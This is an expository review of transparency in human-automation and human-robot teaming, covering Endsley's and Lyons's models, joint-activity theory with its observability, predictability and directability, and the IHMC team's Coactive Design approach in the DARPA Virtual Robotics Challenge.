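According to the abstract of Endsley's 2023 paper on human-AI teams, given in SKYbrary's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, transparency that is "current and prospective" best supports situation awareness, while explainable AI is primarily retrospective and builds mental models. In the imaginary car on the motorway, an outline on the screen around the lorry would be display transparency, because it would show the driver what had caused the braking while it was happening. An account after the trip of why the software misjudges lorries in the next lane would be an explanation, which would come too late for that drive but would prepare the driver for the next one.

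The timing is only a rough guide. The committee notes that a system can explain a recommended course of action before the operator decides on it, and that people sometimes give reasons before they are asked. The squad robot's motive icon gives a reason, but a soldier reads it at a glance while the robot moves, so it belongs with display transparency. In both sets of terms, an answer to "why" can fall on either side, depending in practice on whether the operator has time to think about it.

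The committee thinks that in fast-moving situations, such as flying a plane at 200 feet, people will rely mainly on display transparency to make decisions, and explanations will help mostly by improving their mental models for later. When there is time to study an explanation, as when a doctor considers an AI's diagnosis overnight, both can affect the decision directly.

Explanations do not yet reliably help people understand and predict AI systems. Endsley reports that they have often been more useful to the developers of AI models than to the models' users. She also cites research in which people tended to form highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and held on to them. An explanation given after an operator has formed an inaccurate mental model may not correct it.

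### Whether operators have time for transparency

According to the National Academies committee, the human factors researcher Christopher Miller objects that operators in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review and evaluate an AI system's performance during the action. Transparency would then have to come beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and reviews.

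Airline crews already do something like this when they brief an approach before flying it, so that during the descent they need to notice only departures from the plan. A crew that understood its automation well in advance could manage with a sparse display. Endsley shares Miller's premise that time is limited, but she uses it to argue against explanations. She warns that people making real-time decisions can't examine the factors behind each action, and concludes that the interface should present the information. Miller doubts that they can take it in from the interface either.

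Training goes out of date. Endsley points out in 2019 slides that developers may update a learning system daily, weekly or monthly, so an organisation "can't just train once and be done". A real-time display, by contrast, can show what the system does now.

This shows that training is not enough, but not that a busy operator can read the display. Both sides could be right, in which case the operator would have an outdated model and no attention to spare. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about half a mile in that time. Information that first appears in a crisis comes too late for such a driver, whichever theory the designer follows.

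Evidence on workload somewhat weakens the strongest version of Miller's objection. Most of the workload experiments that the National Academies committee cites found that greater transparency did not raise perceived workload, although one found an increase when the display also showed uncertainty. But the workload people report in an experiment is a limited guide to how much information they could absorb under fire. Letting operators choose how much they see, an obvious compromise, did not help in the study by Tatasciore and colleagues.

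Flight 214 is a difficult case for both positions, because neither the warning the instructor recalled giving in ground school nor the HOLD display in the cockpit helped the pilot when he needed it.

How fast a system changes may matter more to this dispute than either side's general principle. If a developer updates a system between missions, a briefing can cover the changes, and Miller's approach still works as long as someone knows about them. Endsley's recommendation of refresher training also depends on someone knowing about the changes. The committee wants research on quick ways to convey how and when an AI's behaviour has changed, perhaps by comparing it with what the operator already understood. If a system changes its behaviour during a mission, no earlier briefing can describe the change, and the operator has to learn of it from the display or from what the system does.

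## Lyons's robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist working for the US Air Force, distinguished two kinds of transparency in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013). *Robot-to-human transparency* is what a robot conveys about its own purpose, task, analysis and environment. *Robot-of-human transparency* is what it conveys about its model of the person and of how the two share the work. Endsley's 2023 framework also includes this division of work, as something operators must be aware of.

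Lyons uses "robot" for any system that has to act on its own under some uncertainty. His account of transparency also includes information that people receive before or after working with the robot, so it covers training as well as displays.

### Why Lyons wanted a broader definition

Lyons complained that researchers had studied transparency piecemeal. Kim and Hinds (2006) took transparency to mean that people understand why a robot has behaved unexpectedly, while Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) took it to mean that people know how reliable a system is. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people use an unreliable tool for detecting a target in woodland scenes. Trust recovered faster after an error when people learned why the tool had failed.

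Lyons saw merit in each approach, but an operator could have all three kinds of information and still not understand the situation. An operator might know that a search robot finds nine out of ten victims, how it combines its sensor readings, and why it doubled back yesterday, but not what it is doing now, whether it will obey an order to return, or which of them is supposed to be watching the river.

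Lyons also expected transparency to matter more as robots gain autonomy, citing Kim and Hinds's finding that explanations shifted more blame onto the robot when it had greater autonomy. This is weak support, because the finding concerns whom people blame after a mistake, not how well they work with the robot.

### Four models of the robot

Lyons calls each body of information a model. One of his examples, a flying search-and-rescue robot, can illustrate all four robot-to-human models.

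The *intentional model* covers why the robot exists and how it will treat people. Lyons includes the robot's priorities and what he calls its moral philosophy, meaning the rules its designers gave it for dealing with humans. If the robot can override an order, people should know beforehand that it can, and when and why it would. Purpose has a broader meaning here than in the first level of the SAT model, where it means only the agent's current goal.

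The *task model* covers the steps of the job, the robot's current goal, its progress, its capabilities under present conditions and its mistakes. Lyons divides the rescue mission into phases: identify the emergency location, calculate a route, travel there, search for victims, check them for signs of life, notify emergency personnel and return to base. A long hover over one spot makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault to one who knows that the robot is trying to return to base.

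The robot moves the same way in both cases, so watching it more closely would not help. A label naming the phase would, and the operator could also check the robot's behavior against it. If the label reads "returning to base" and the robot is stationary, the operator can tell that something is wrong, rather than mistaking a stalled robot for a careful one.

A robot can describe its activity accurately and still mislead the operator. If it mistakes a sun-warmed rock for a person, it will report that it is checking for signs of life, and the operator will wait. The task model offers some protection because it also covers the robot's capabilities. In Lyons's example, the robot warns that its sensors are worse at detecting life in mountainous terrain. The operator can then use a different machine, send a search party, or let the robot continue and expect less of it.

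The *analytical model* covers how the robot processes data and reaches decisions. Lyons imagines a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this, and who hears that someone has tampered with the ground sensors, can take over more of the navigation by hand. The robot may be unable to detect the tampering, so the mission can depend on the operator knowing how the robot works.

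The *environment model* covers what the robot has registered about terrain, weather, threats and time pressure. A robot might climb to avoid hostile fire and report that its sensors work less well at the new altitude. This is nearly the same as the warning about mountains, which Lyons puts under the task model. The boundaries between his models are no firmer than those between the SAT levels, so designers needn't spend long deciding where an item belongs.

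### Two models of the person

Under the *teamwork model*, the robot should convey which tasks it is responsible for, which the human is responsible for, and how much autonomy it currently has. Lyons suggests describing this split with four stages from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000): acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and acting on it. The rescue robot might handle the first two and let a person decide where to send the medics. Lyons expects this information to help people predict what the robot will do.

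Flight 214 shows how a teamwork model differs from a display of the machine's state. The cockpit display read HOLD, which described what the autothrottle was doing. A teamwork display would have shown that the pilots were now responsible for airspeed. The crew might have missed that message too, but a pilot who saw it would not have needed to remember how HOLD worked.

The *human state model* covers the robot's estimate of the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. In Lyons's examples, a robot that detects overload might recommend taking on more of the work while the person recovers. One that detects frustration, anger or fear might ask whether the person needs help. One that detects fatigue might alert the person or, if safety is at stake, take control. Carmakers were already developing such systems for fatigue when he wrote.

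### Which way the information flows

Robot-of-human transparency means that the robot shows people what it has registered about them. The term is easy to misread as meaning that people inform the robot about themselves.

Suppose a car's software infers from erratic steering that the driver is sleepy. In Lyons's 2013 sense, transparency begins when the car shows the driver that it has classed them as sleepy. Collecting the steering data and making the inference don't count as transparency, and neither does leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead without telling the driver why. If the driver presses a button marked "tired", the driver becomes more transparent to the car, but the car becomes no more transparent to the driver.

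Some researchers have confused these two terms. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the robot-of-human factors as information that passes from the human to the automation. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer for improved HRI* (2024) defines robot-of-human transparency as Lyons did, but then uses the term for information that the robot receives from the person. Bhaskara keeps Lyons's original direction, from the robot to the human.

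Lyons is partly responsible, because some of his 2013 examples, such as the robot that takes control from a tired operator, are more about how the robot uses its estimate of the operator's state than how it discloses that estimate. In *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reversed the direction by defining the human state dimension as communicating information about the operator to the technology. They attribute this definition to the 2013 paper.

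A designer who follows the reversed definition will fit sensors that track the operator's heart rate and gaze, and may consider the job finished even though the operator is only monitored more closely and knows no more about the robot.

### Training as well as displays

Miller wants operators to learn about a system beforehand, and Endsley wants the interface to inform them in real time. In 2013 Lyons proposed building transparency into both training and the human-robot interface. Training on the system can teach operators the intentional and analytical models. Practice alongside the robot can teach them the task, environment and teamwork models, as well as how the robot adapts to a person's state. The interface can then show what changes from moment to moment.

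Researchers often test novices in short sessions with a robot, and Lyons warned that people who understood the robot deeply might perceive it and rely on it quite differently. He also cites a study in which people who worked with unreliable automation adopted better strategies for calibrating their trust than people who worked with highly reliable automation, who became complacent. Practice sessions should therefore include failures, which are rare on the job when automation is reliable.

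In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) developed the training side of transparency. They asked how to certify a system whose behaviour its testers cannot fully predict, and proposed exercises that get harder, with fewer hints and explanations, as the trainee improves. A trainee might learn the system's limits by watching it handle conflicting goals or faulty sensor data. Their example of live information is satellite navigation, which shows the route and the driver's position and announces when it is recalculating or has lost its signal.

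The division between training and display, put together from these papers and from the 2014 paper discussed below, looks roughly like this.

| Model | Learned in training | Shown during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Purpose, priorities, when it may override people | Appearance and manner |
| Analytical | How it processes data and decides | The reason for a particular action |
| Task | Where it performs well and badly | Current step, progress, failures |
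| Environment | How it senses its surroundings | Weather, terrain, threats |
| Teamwork | How to coordinate with it | Who has which task now |
| Human state | How it adapts to a person's condition | Workload, stress, performance trends |

### Shared awareness and shared intent

Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, redefined transparency as a method for establishing shared intent and shared awareness between a human and a machine. They put the intentional model under shared intent and the other five models under shared awareness.

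To support shared awareness, they suggest a process map that shows each step of the mission, marks the one in progress and indicates which steps belong to the robot and which to the person. If the signal drops, the display could show a range of possible positions based on the robot's earlier waypoints. When a robot turns up somewhere unexpected, it could give a short debrief, as a soldier would to a commanding officer, covering when the mission changed, why, and what the change achieved, with more detail on request. This would give a busy operator the reason for a deviation without constant updates on everything else.

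They also explain why a robot's usefulness can depend on people understanding its intent. Drones surveyed the damage after the 2011 tsunami in Japan and the 2013 typhoon in the Philippines. If such a drone were sent to find people in need and were free to leave its planned route, an operator who did not understand a detour might cancel it, which would defeat the purpose of giving the drone that freedom.

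Lyons and Havig's ideas for conveying intent through social cues are weaker. They want a robot's appearance to match its function, so a security robot might be large or carry a visible weapon. They also suggest that a robot could use phrases such as "My recommended course of action is in your best interests", or show guilt after going against a person's wishes. Such cues may well affect people. Lyons and Havig cite research in which people judged short-haired robots better suited to repairs and long-haired ones better suited to caregiving. But hair length doesn't indicate what a robot can do, and a badly programmed robot can display the phrase about best interests as easily as a well-programmed one. A cue like this conveys intent only if the software makes it appear when, and only when, it is true.

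A later experiment, published in 2020 by Guznov, Lyons and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that friendly wording helps. People supervised a ground robot that sent them text messages. The researchers varied how much information the messages contained and whether they used "We" statements to suggest that robot and human belonged to one team. More information had both benefits and limitations. The team wording was ineffective, and the researchers thought it might have done harm.

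The proposals also fall short of "shared" intent. Two parties share an intent only if each has some understanding of the other's, but nearly everything on Lyons and Havig's list is information the robot gives the person. Lyons has since worked on transparency from the person to the robot, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, which he co-wrote with Holder, Huang and colleagues.

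### An experiment with airline pilots

In *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, Lyons and colleagues tested whether giving reasons for a recommendation makes people trust it more. Thirteen commercial pilots, 12 of whom had flown more than 10,000 hours, each sat at a simulated ground station and had to divert and land six aircraft in each of six scenarios. A NASA planning tool recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft.

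The pilots saw three versions of the recommendation, with two scenarios for each:

- The *baseline* version gave the airport, runway, runway length, type of approach and distance.
- The *value* version added the probability of landing on the first attempt. A figure of 55 percent meant a 45 percent chance of having to go around and try again, not of crashing.
- The *logic* version added the reasons for the recommendation, covering the route, the approach and the landing.

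After each version, the pilots filled in a seven-item questionnaire about their trust in the tool. Trust was highest for the logic version and lowest for the baseline, and the differences were statistically significant (F(2, 22) = 4.39, p < 0.05). An earlier study had found the same pattern with a simpler, static task.

Pilots also tended to trust the baseline less after seeing one of the fuller versions, perhaps because they noticed what was missing. The versions could be shown in six orders, so only two or three pilots saw each order. The researchers corrected for order in their main analysis, apparently by entering it as a single number from 1 to 6, although the numbers are only labels. With so small a sample, the result is suggestive at best.

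The result is also only about trust. Lyons and colleagues do not report whether the pilots followed good recommendations more often or questioned doubtful ones more often, so the logic version could have improved their judgement or merely reassured them. The scenarios could have helped distinguish these possibilities, because in each one three of the six aircraft had a landing option with a high probability of success and the other three had only poor options. A pilot with calibrated trust should have been more confident about the first three. But the pilots completed the questionnaire after both scenarios for a version, so each score mixes confidence in the good options with confidence in the poor ones.

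The experiment covers only the analytical model, so it studies one aspect of transparency in isolation, a practice Lyons had criticised in 2013. This was a reasonable way to start, but the experiment provides no evidence for the broader account.

### Whether a fatigue alert reveals the person or the robot

A robot that reports "you are tired" seems to reveal something about the operator. A critic could say that the human state model does not belong in transparency if transparency means seeing into the machine.

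The best reply is that the alert discloses the robot's estimate of the operator. If that estimate is wrong and the operator is wide awake, the operator learns nothing about themselves from the alert but a good deal about the robot, including why it is about to take control. Seeing the estimate lets the operator understand and object to a takeover that would otherwise look like a malfunction.

The reply works only for estimates that affect what the robot does. If a robot displays the operator's pulse but never uses it, the display explains none of the robot's behaviour. As a rough test, designers can show the person the estimates the robot acts on and ask why it collects any others.

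It also matters who sees the estimate. In Lyons's 2013 example, the robot alerts the tired person. In 2014, Lyons and Havig wrote that the system should display measures of the human's workload, stress and performance trends, but they didn't specify to whom. Such a display lets soldiers see how the robot is assessing them if it is on their own screens, but on a commander's screen it exposes their condition to the commander. The commander may have a good reason to look, since a squad shouldn't depend on someone who can't stay awake, but that reason is about supervising soldiers, and calling the display "transparency" doesn't justify it.

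Monitoring has drawbacks even when only the operator sees the result. Operators who know that the robot will take control of the vehicle if they show signs of fatigue have a motive to hide those signs, which would make the robot's estimate less accurate. Concealing the monitoring might avoid this, but the robot would then be assessing the operator in secret and acting on the assessment. Lyons's account at least rules out secret monitoring, though it doesn't settle whether the robot should monitor the person at all.

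### Six models and no order of priority

The other main objection is that Lyons's 2013 paper offers a checklist of six kinds of information without ranking them, and an operator supervising several robots cannot take in all six for each robot. Lyons warned that too much information could confuse and frustrate people, and in 2014 he and Havig added that badly chosen information can leave users more uncertain than before. Designers cannot tell from these warnings which information to leave out.

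The best answer is to divide the information between training and display. If operators learn the intentional and analytical models beforehand, the display mainly has to cover the task, the environment and the division of labour. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons and colleagues say the analytical model probably belongs in training because it could overload an operator in a demanding situation.

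This seems to contradict the pilot experiment from the same year, in which showing reasons on the screen produced the highest trust. The conflict disappears once the analytical model is split into two parts. The first is how the planning tool generally weighs weather against runway length, which takes time to learn and rarely changes, so it suits training. The second is why the tool chose a particular runway for a particular aircraft, which takes a few lines to explain and changes with every recommendation, so it has to be on the screen. Lyons's definition covers both without making the distinction designers most need.

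The timing of an explanation can also matter. *Certifiable Trust* describes an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) in which a robot made navigation errors while guiding people through a virtual building, then offered to lead them to an exit in an emergency. An apology or explanation straight after the errors made no difference to trust, but the same words just before people decided whether to follow the robot restored trust completely. Lyons and his co-authors conclude that a system has to give its reasons at the right moment. The result is also a little alarming, because a few well-timed words were enough to make people follow a robot in an emergency when it had just shown that it was bad at finding its way.

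Lyons's own group has given the least guidance on the human state model, the part of the account that most clearly separates it from the SAT model. The group's *Certifiable Trust* lists recommendations for designers, testers and users by transparency factor, but all three entries for human state read "not covered".

The operator still has to divide attention among three models on the display. Lyons does not state a rule for what to show first, but the example of the hovering robot suggests that it should be whatever would change the operator's next decision. That is the robot's phase while it hovers and the warning about its sensors once it enters the mountains. Lyons and Havig come close to this rule when they compare a robot display to a hospital status board that highlights the most important information, but they don't say what makes information important. Experiments have done little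 to settle the question. Of the 17 experiments published between 2000 and early 2021 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used the SAT model and one used Lyons's.

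## Observability and directability in joint-activity theory

Lyons gave designers six kinds of information to convey but no rule for choosing among them. Joint-activity theory provides one. Designers work out how the operator's and agent's tasks depend on each other, then identify what each party must be able to see, predict and change for the work to succeed. Seeing and predicting also appear in the SAT model and in Endsley's work, but no definition of transparency discussed so far requires that the operator be able to change what the agent is doing.

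### From conversation to teamwork

The theory began with Herbert Clark's *Using Language* (1996), a study of how people coordinate when they talk. Clark called an activity joint when, over a series of actions, what each party does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing a duet are engaged in a joint activity because each has to adjust to the other, which would not be true if they played the same piece in separate rooms.

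*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Clark's account to relay races, road traffic, football coaching and automation. It starts from the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together. In the paper's example, Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because only she knows the way. If Alice has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than usual and tells Bob before she leaves the convoy. If Bob has only heard secondhand that she agreed, he may see her turn down side streets, decide that she is lost and drive off on his own.

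Parties who have made this agreement then need three things to coordinate:

- *Interpredictability* means that each can predict the other's actions reasonably well, and acts in a way the other can predict.
- *Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on.
- *Directability* means that each can deliberately change what the other is doing when conditions or priorities change.

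Common ground lets people understand each other with few words. Klein and colleagues describe a brain operation in which the patient's heart slowed while the senior anaesthetist was out of the room. A junior colleague corrected this, but the heart then beat too fast. The senior anaesthetist returned, looked at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat, and the junior replied that it was better than a slow one. From this the senior anaesthetist could tell what had happened, and the two began working out why the heart had slowed.

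Klein and colleagues treat common ground as something people have to keep repairing, because it wears away as a situation changes. In a flight simulation, an airline crew faced a fuel leak in one wing but suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would lighten the wing and affect the aircraft's handling, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he could keep it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

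Klein and colleagues found one pattern often enough to name it the fundamental common ground breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't realize they are supposed to know it, so they never ask, and the first person takes their silence as confirmation.

Clark's "joint action ladder" helps explain where such breakdowns start. For a message to work, the recipient has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts on a message has almost certainly read it, but a message can be received without being read. It is therefore unsafe to infer that a crew knew the mode because the display showed it. On flight 214, the cockpit displayed the change to HOLD, but none of the three pilots took it in.

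### Why observability takes more than data

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already identified observability and directability as the two characteristics that designers must build into an agent from the start. They objected to the habit of blaming human error whenever people and machines perform badly together. They argued that many human-machine systems work only because people make up for machines that communicate and cooperate poorly.

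They write that users need to see what agents are doing and will do next "relative to the state of the process". Users therefore need to see what the agent's activity means for the work in hand, as well as accurate data about the agent.

A simulator study by Sarter and Woods (2000) shows the difference. A pilot programs an approach to one runway, including altitude limits at several points on the way down. Air traffic control then switches the aircraft to the parallel runway. The pilot enters the new runway into the flight computer, which deletes all the altitude limits, although they still apply. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Another 12 noticed at some point but could not recover before the aircraft broke a limit. The other two recovered in time.

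Nothing on the displays was false, but a pilot could catch the deletion only by noticing that something was missing, remembering what it was and realising that it still mattered. Klein and colleagues point out that a human colleague would have kept the limits, because both people would know that a change of runway did not affect those limits.

A designer could address this problem in three ways. A message listing the deleted limits would make the deletion observable. Software that kept the limits would behave as pilots expect, so it would need no message. A button that restored the limits might have helped some of the 12 pilots who noticed the deletion but ran out of time.

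Automation can also hide how much of its capacity it is using. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes automation that compensates for uneven lift when ice forms on a wing. The crew may not know that anything is wrong until the automation is close to its limit, and then they have to take over an aircraft that is suddenly difficult to fly. Even if a display accurately showed that the autopilot was holding course, the crew would still need to know how much of its control authority it was using to do so.

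Klein, Woods and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy, an alarm with a fixed threshold, works well, because it ignores circumstances and so tends to sound too early and too often, or too late. A good human colleague judges when a problem is worth mentioning, but Klein and colleagues admit that giving machines this judgement would stretch the technology of 2004.

People who share a screen have the same difficulty knowing what the others have noticed. During an Army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The brigade commander couldn't tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the person to check.

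Chen and colleagues could accept most of this, since their definition also requires an interface that makes comprehension possible. Their SAT levels sort information about an agent, and the deleted altitude limits would fit at level 1 as part of its current plan. Joint-activity theorists start instead from what the pilot believes the pilot and agent have already agreed, so they see the deletion as something the pilot urgently needs to know.

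### Three requirements and ten challenges

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned the theory into a method for designing robots. Most of them worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) or at Delft University of Technology. They define their three requirements, which they abbreviate to OPD, as follows:

- *Observability* means making relevant aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, observable to others. It also involves being able to observe and interpret the signals that others give.
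- *Predictability* means acting predictably enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. In return, one takes their actions into account.
- *Directability* means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to be directed by them.

Johnson and colleagues treat legibility as part of predictability, although the two are separate ideas. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly.

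Observability, predictability and directability apply in both directions, so the robot must also be able to observe, predict and direct its operator. Directability is broader than control because it includes suggestions and warnings as well as orders. For example, a robot that warns its operator about a flooded road is directing the operator.

The three requirements cover most of the ten challenges that Klein, Woods and colleagues set for designers of automated teammates. Johnson and colleagues match the requirements to the challenges roughly as follows.

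| Requirement | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Observability | Make status and intentions obvious (5); interpret the signals of others (6); help to manage attention (9) |
| Predictability | Enter into a Basic Compact (1); model what others intend and do (2); be mutually predictable (3) |
| Directability | Accept direction (4); negotiate goals (7) |
| Not matched to one requirement | Support collaborative planning (8); keep down the costs of coordination (10) |

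The fifth challenge, making status and intentions obvious, is close to the purpose of the SAT model. Most of the other challenges concern how the agent behaves or what it can understand about the person, and a designer could fully meet the fifth while ignoring them. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can really enter into a Basic Compact or hold common ground. Klein, Woods and colleagues expected agents to do so only in the limited way that a young child or a novice can.

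Some of the challenges conflict. Klein, Woods and colleagues note that an agent that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict. The operator may then be reluctant to adapt in return, for fear of adding to the confusion. People can reduce this problem by setting *policies*, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that they can impose and change without rewriting its code. For example, an operator might forbid a search robot to enter any building without approval. The operator still can't predict which streets it will search, but can rely on it not to enter buildings without approval. The policy is a form of directability that produces some predictability, even if the operator doesn't understand how the robot chooses its route.

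### Hard and soft interdependence

To decide what a particular robot and operator need, Johnson and colleagues start with *capacity*, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a party needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. *Interdependence* is the set of relationships the parties use to manage such dependencies.

Interdependence is *hard* when the activity can't proceed without it. A robot that can lift 50 pounds, for example, needs help with anything heavier. *Soft* interdependence is optional, and the parties choose it because it improves their performance. A robot may recognise coffee mugs most of the time but make fewer mistakes if a person can help, and it may work out the shortest route much faster than the person can. People constantly help one another in this way, by mentioning that they are running late or that it has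 started to rain. Johnson and colleagues observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft interdependence.

Meeting one dependence can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around also needs a way to tell the dog where to go, which they didn't need before they had the dog. Similarly, when robot designers automate a function, they can leave the operator with the new job of steering or checking it.

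The idea of soft interdependence came partly from dissatisfaction with scales of autonomy. The best known, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, has ten levels, ranging from the human doing everything to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the human. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that such a level is of little use in describing a machine unless one also specifies the task. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The vehicles in a DARPA driving competition, for example, could navigate a course on their own but could not go to the shop for groceries.

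The need for transparency does not necessarily shrink as a robot becomes more autonomous, although a scale of this kind suggests that it does. With soft interdependence, a robot that can do the whole job alone may still do it better if a person can spot its mistakes, and the person can do that only if the robot is observable. Endsley's automation conundrum supports the same conclusion.

This argument would no longer apply if a robot became better than its operator at every part of a job, including catching its own errors. In the method's terms, the operator would have no capacity to support the robot, and the only viable option would be to let it work alone. Anyone who still wanted to see what it was doing would need another reason, such as holding its owner to account.

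### How to derive the requirements: a robot and an obstacle

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot that Terrence Fong described in a 2001 thesis. The robot can steer around obstacles, but it can't always tell whether an obstacle is impassable, like a rock, or passable, like tall grass.

1. List the capacities that the task needs. The robot has to sense the obstacle, interpret it and steer.
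2. Rate each party on each capacity. The robot senses and steers well but interprets imperfectly, and a person can interpret too.
3. Decide which relationships to support. Here the designer chooses to let the person help with interpretation. This is soft interdependence, because the robot could go on guessing.
4. Ask what the person needs in order to help. Nobody can judge an obstacle without sensing it, so the person must be able to see it. This is an observability requirement.
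5. Ask how the help takes effect. The person's judgement has to change what the robot does, which is a directability requirement.
6. Ask what each must be able to count on. The person relies on the robot to ask before it proceeds, which is a predictability requirement.

Fong's solution was a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question when the robot was unsure. The answer determined what the robot did next. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

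The derivation produces a very short list. The list leaves out battery level, planned route and how the robot classifies obstacles, because the operator doesn't need them to answer this question.

The answer is only as good as the ratings in the second step. The robot in this example asks for help when it is unsure, so it has to recognise its own uncertainty. If it confidently mistakes a ditch for a shadow, it will drive in without asking, and the operator will have had no chance to object, although the design meets all three requirements. A careful designer could catch this by listing "recognising its own uncertainty" as a further capacity and rating the robot poorly on it. The operator would then need some way to see obstacles that the robot has judged passable, and to stop it. But the method doesn't prompt the designer to list that capacity. The National Academies committee was worried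 about this failure to recognise uncertainty when it asked for research on systems that can't detect that they are near their limits.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The method had a public trial in 2013 in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a software competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held as the first phase of a larger contest to develop robots for disaster work. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, in three tasks: walking through mud, over hills and across debris; picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning a valve; and getting into a car, driving it along a road with obstacles and getting out. Each team attempted five versions of each task, whose details DARPA had kept secret, and had 30 minutes per attempt. To encourage autonomy, DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second and limited bandwidth.

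Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. The IHMC team, which had used Coactive Design, came first with 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute was second with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34.

The IHMC team decided early on to build a partnership between robot and operator rather than to maximise the robot's autonomy. For picking up the hose, for example, their analysis assigned the work in three ways. With a half-second delay, the operator could do almost nothing to help the robot balance, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator and hard for the robot, so the team left it to the operator. Either could position the hand for grasping, but neither did so reliably, so the team supported both ways of doing it.

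The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose into place on a three-dimensional model of the scene. The virtual hose also let the operator see and correct errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. As that estimate drifted over time, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could drag it back. The operator made 34 such adjustments over the five hose runs.

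The most instructive episode was the team's attempt to automate the grasp. They recorded the movements from a successful attempt and had the robot replay them from start to finish. The robot couldn't verify its grasp and didn't always place its hand correctly, and continuous playback gave the operator no chance to check. After many failures, the team judged this approach too brittle.

They then had the robot play the script one step at a time, with graphics showing the next movement. This made the robot observable and predictable, and the operator could now see a bad grasp coming. But the operator could only respond by abandoning the script and writing a new one, so the team judged this version insufficient as well. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

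The operator used this freedom often. The team ran 50 scripts over five hose runs, about ten in each, and only half ran without intervention. In an average hose run, the operator paused nine times to check progress and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight by retrying, adjusting or taking another approach.

The second version is a useful test for any definition of transparency that requires only understanding. Its operator knew what the robot was doing, could see what it would do next and could tell that it was going to fail. By most definitions, the system was transparent, but it still didn't work well enough to use.

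### What a competition entry can prove

DARPA's contest was a demanding test in some ways, because every team faced the same tasks without knowing the details in advance, and the organisers had no stake in any theory of teamwork. The result shows that a team can use this method to build a working system, and that relying heavily on an operator need not be a handicap, even under rules meant to favour autonomy. The IHMC team accepted a small bandwidth penalty for involving the operator, but it still scored better on DARPA's measure of bandwidth saved than five of the other eight teams in the published results.

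The result can't show that the method caused the win. The team may have had better programmers, a better operator or better walking software, and the walking software had little to do with observability or directability. Nobody entered the same robot with those features removed. Johnson and colleagues also don't describe how the other teams designed their systems, some of which may have been just as observable and directable. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same mechanisms without their method.

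They attribute their score to their system's ability to recover rather than to flawless performance, and one comparison does fit that explanation. Their robot and the second-placed team's each fell 12 times, but the second-placed team scored 13 fewer points. Falling less often therefore can't explain the difference. Better recovery could, but so could speed or skill at the parts of the tasks where robots don't fall.

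The script figures are better evidence, because they compare versions of one system with the same team and task. But Johnson and colleagues give no failure count for the first two versions and say only that they were inadequate. Eight recoveries from eight failures is also a small sample. If recovery attempts were independent, the true rate of failed recoveries could be as high as about 31 percent and still produce eight straight recoveries about one time in 20. The robot's operators also belonged to the team that had built it, so the result is little guide to how a firefighter with a week's training would manage.

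### Enough observability, and for whom

Johnson and colleagues write that the designer's goal is to attain enough of the three qualities to support the relationships the designer has chosen, not to maximise or minimise them. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. By this standard, an item on Lyons's unranked list belongs on the screen if one of the parties needs it to do their part.

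Coordination takes time and effort, which is another reason to do no more of it than the work needs. Klein and colleagues list several burdens, including the time people spend waiting for each other and the effort of handing work over. They give the example of a 400-metre relay with 24 runners instead of four. Each runner would be fresher, but the team would lose more time in the handovers than it gained.

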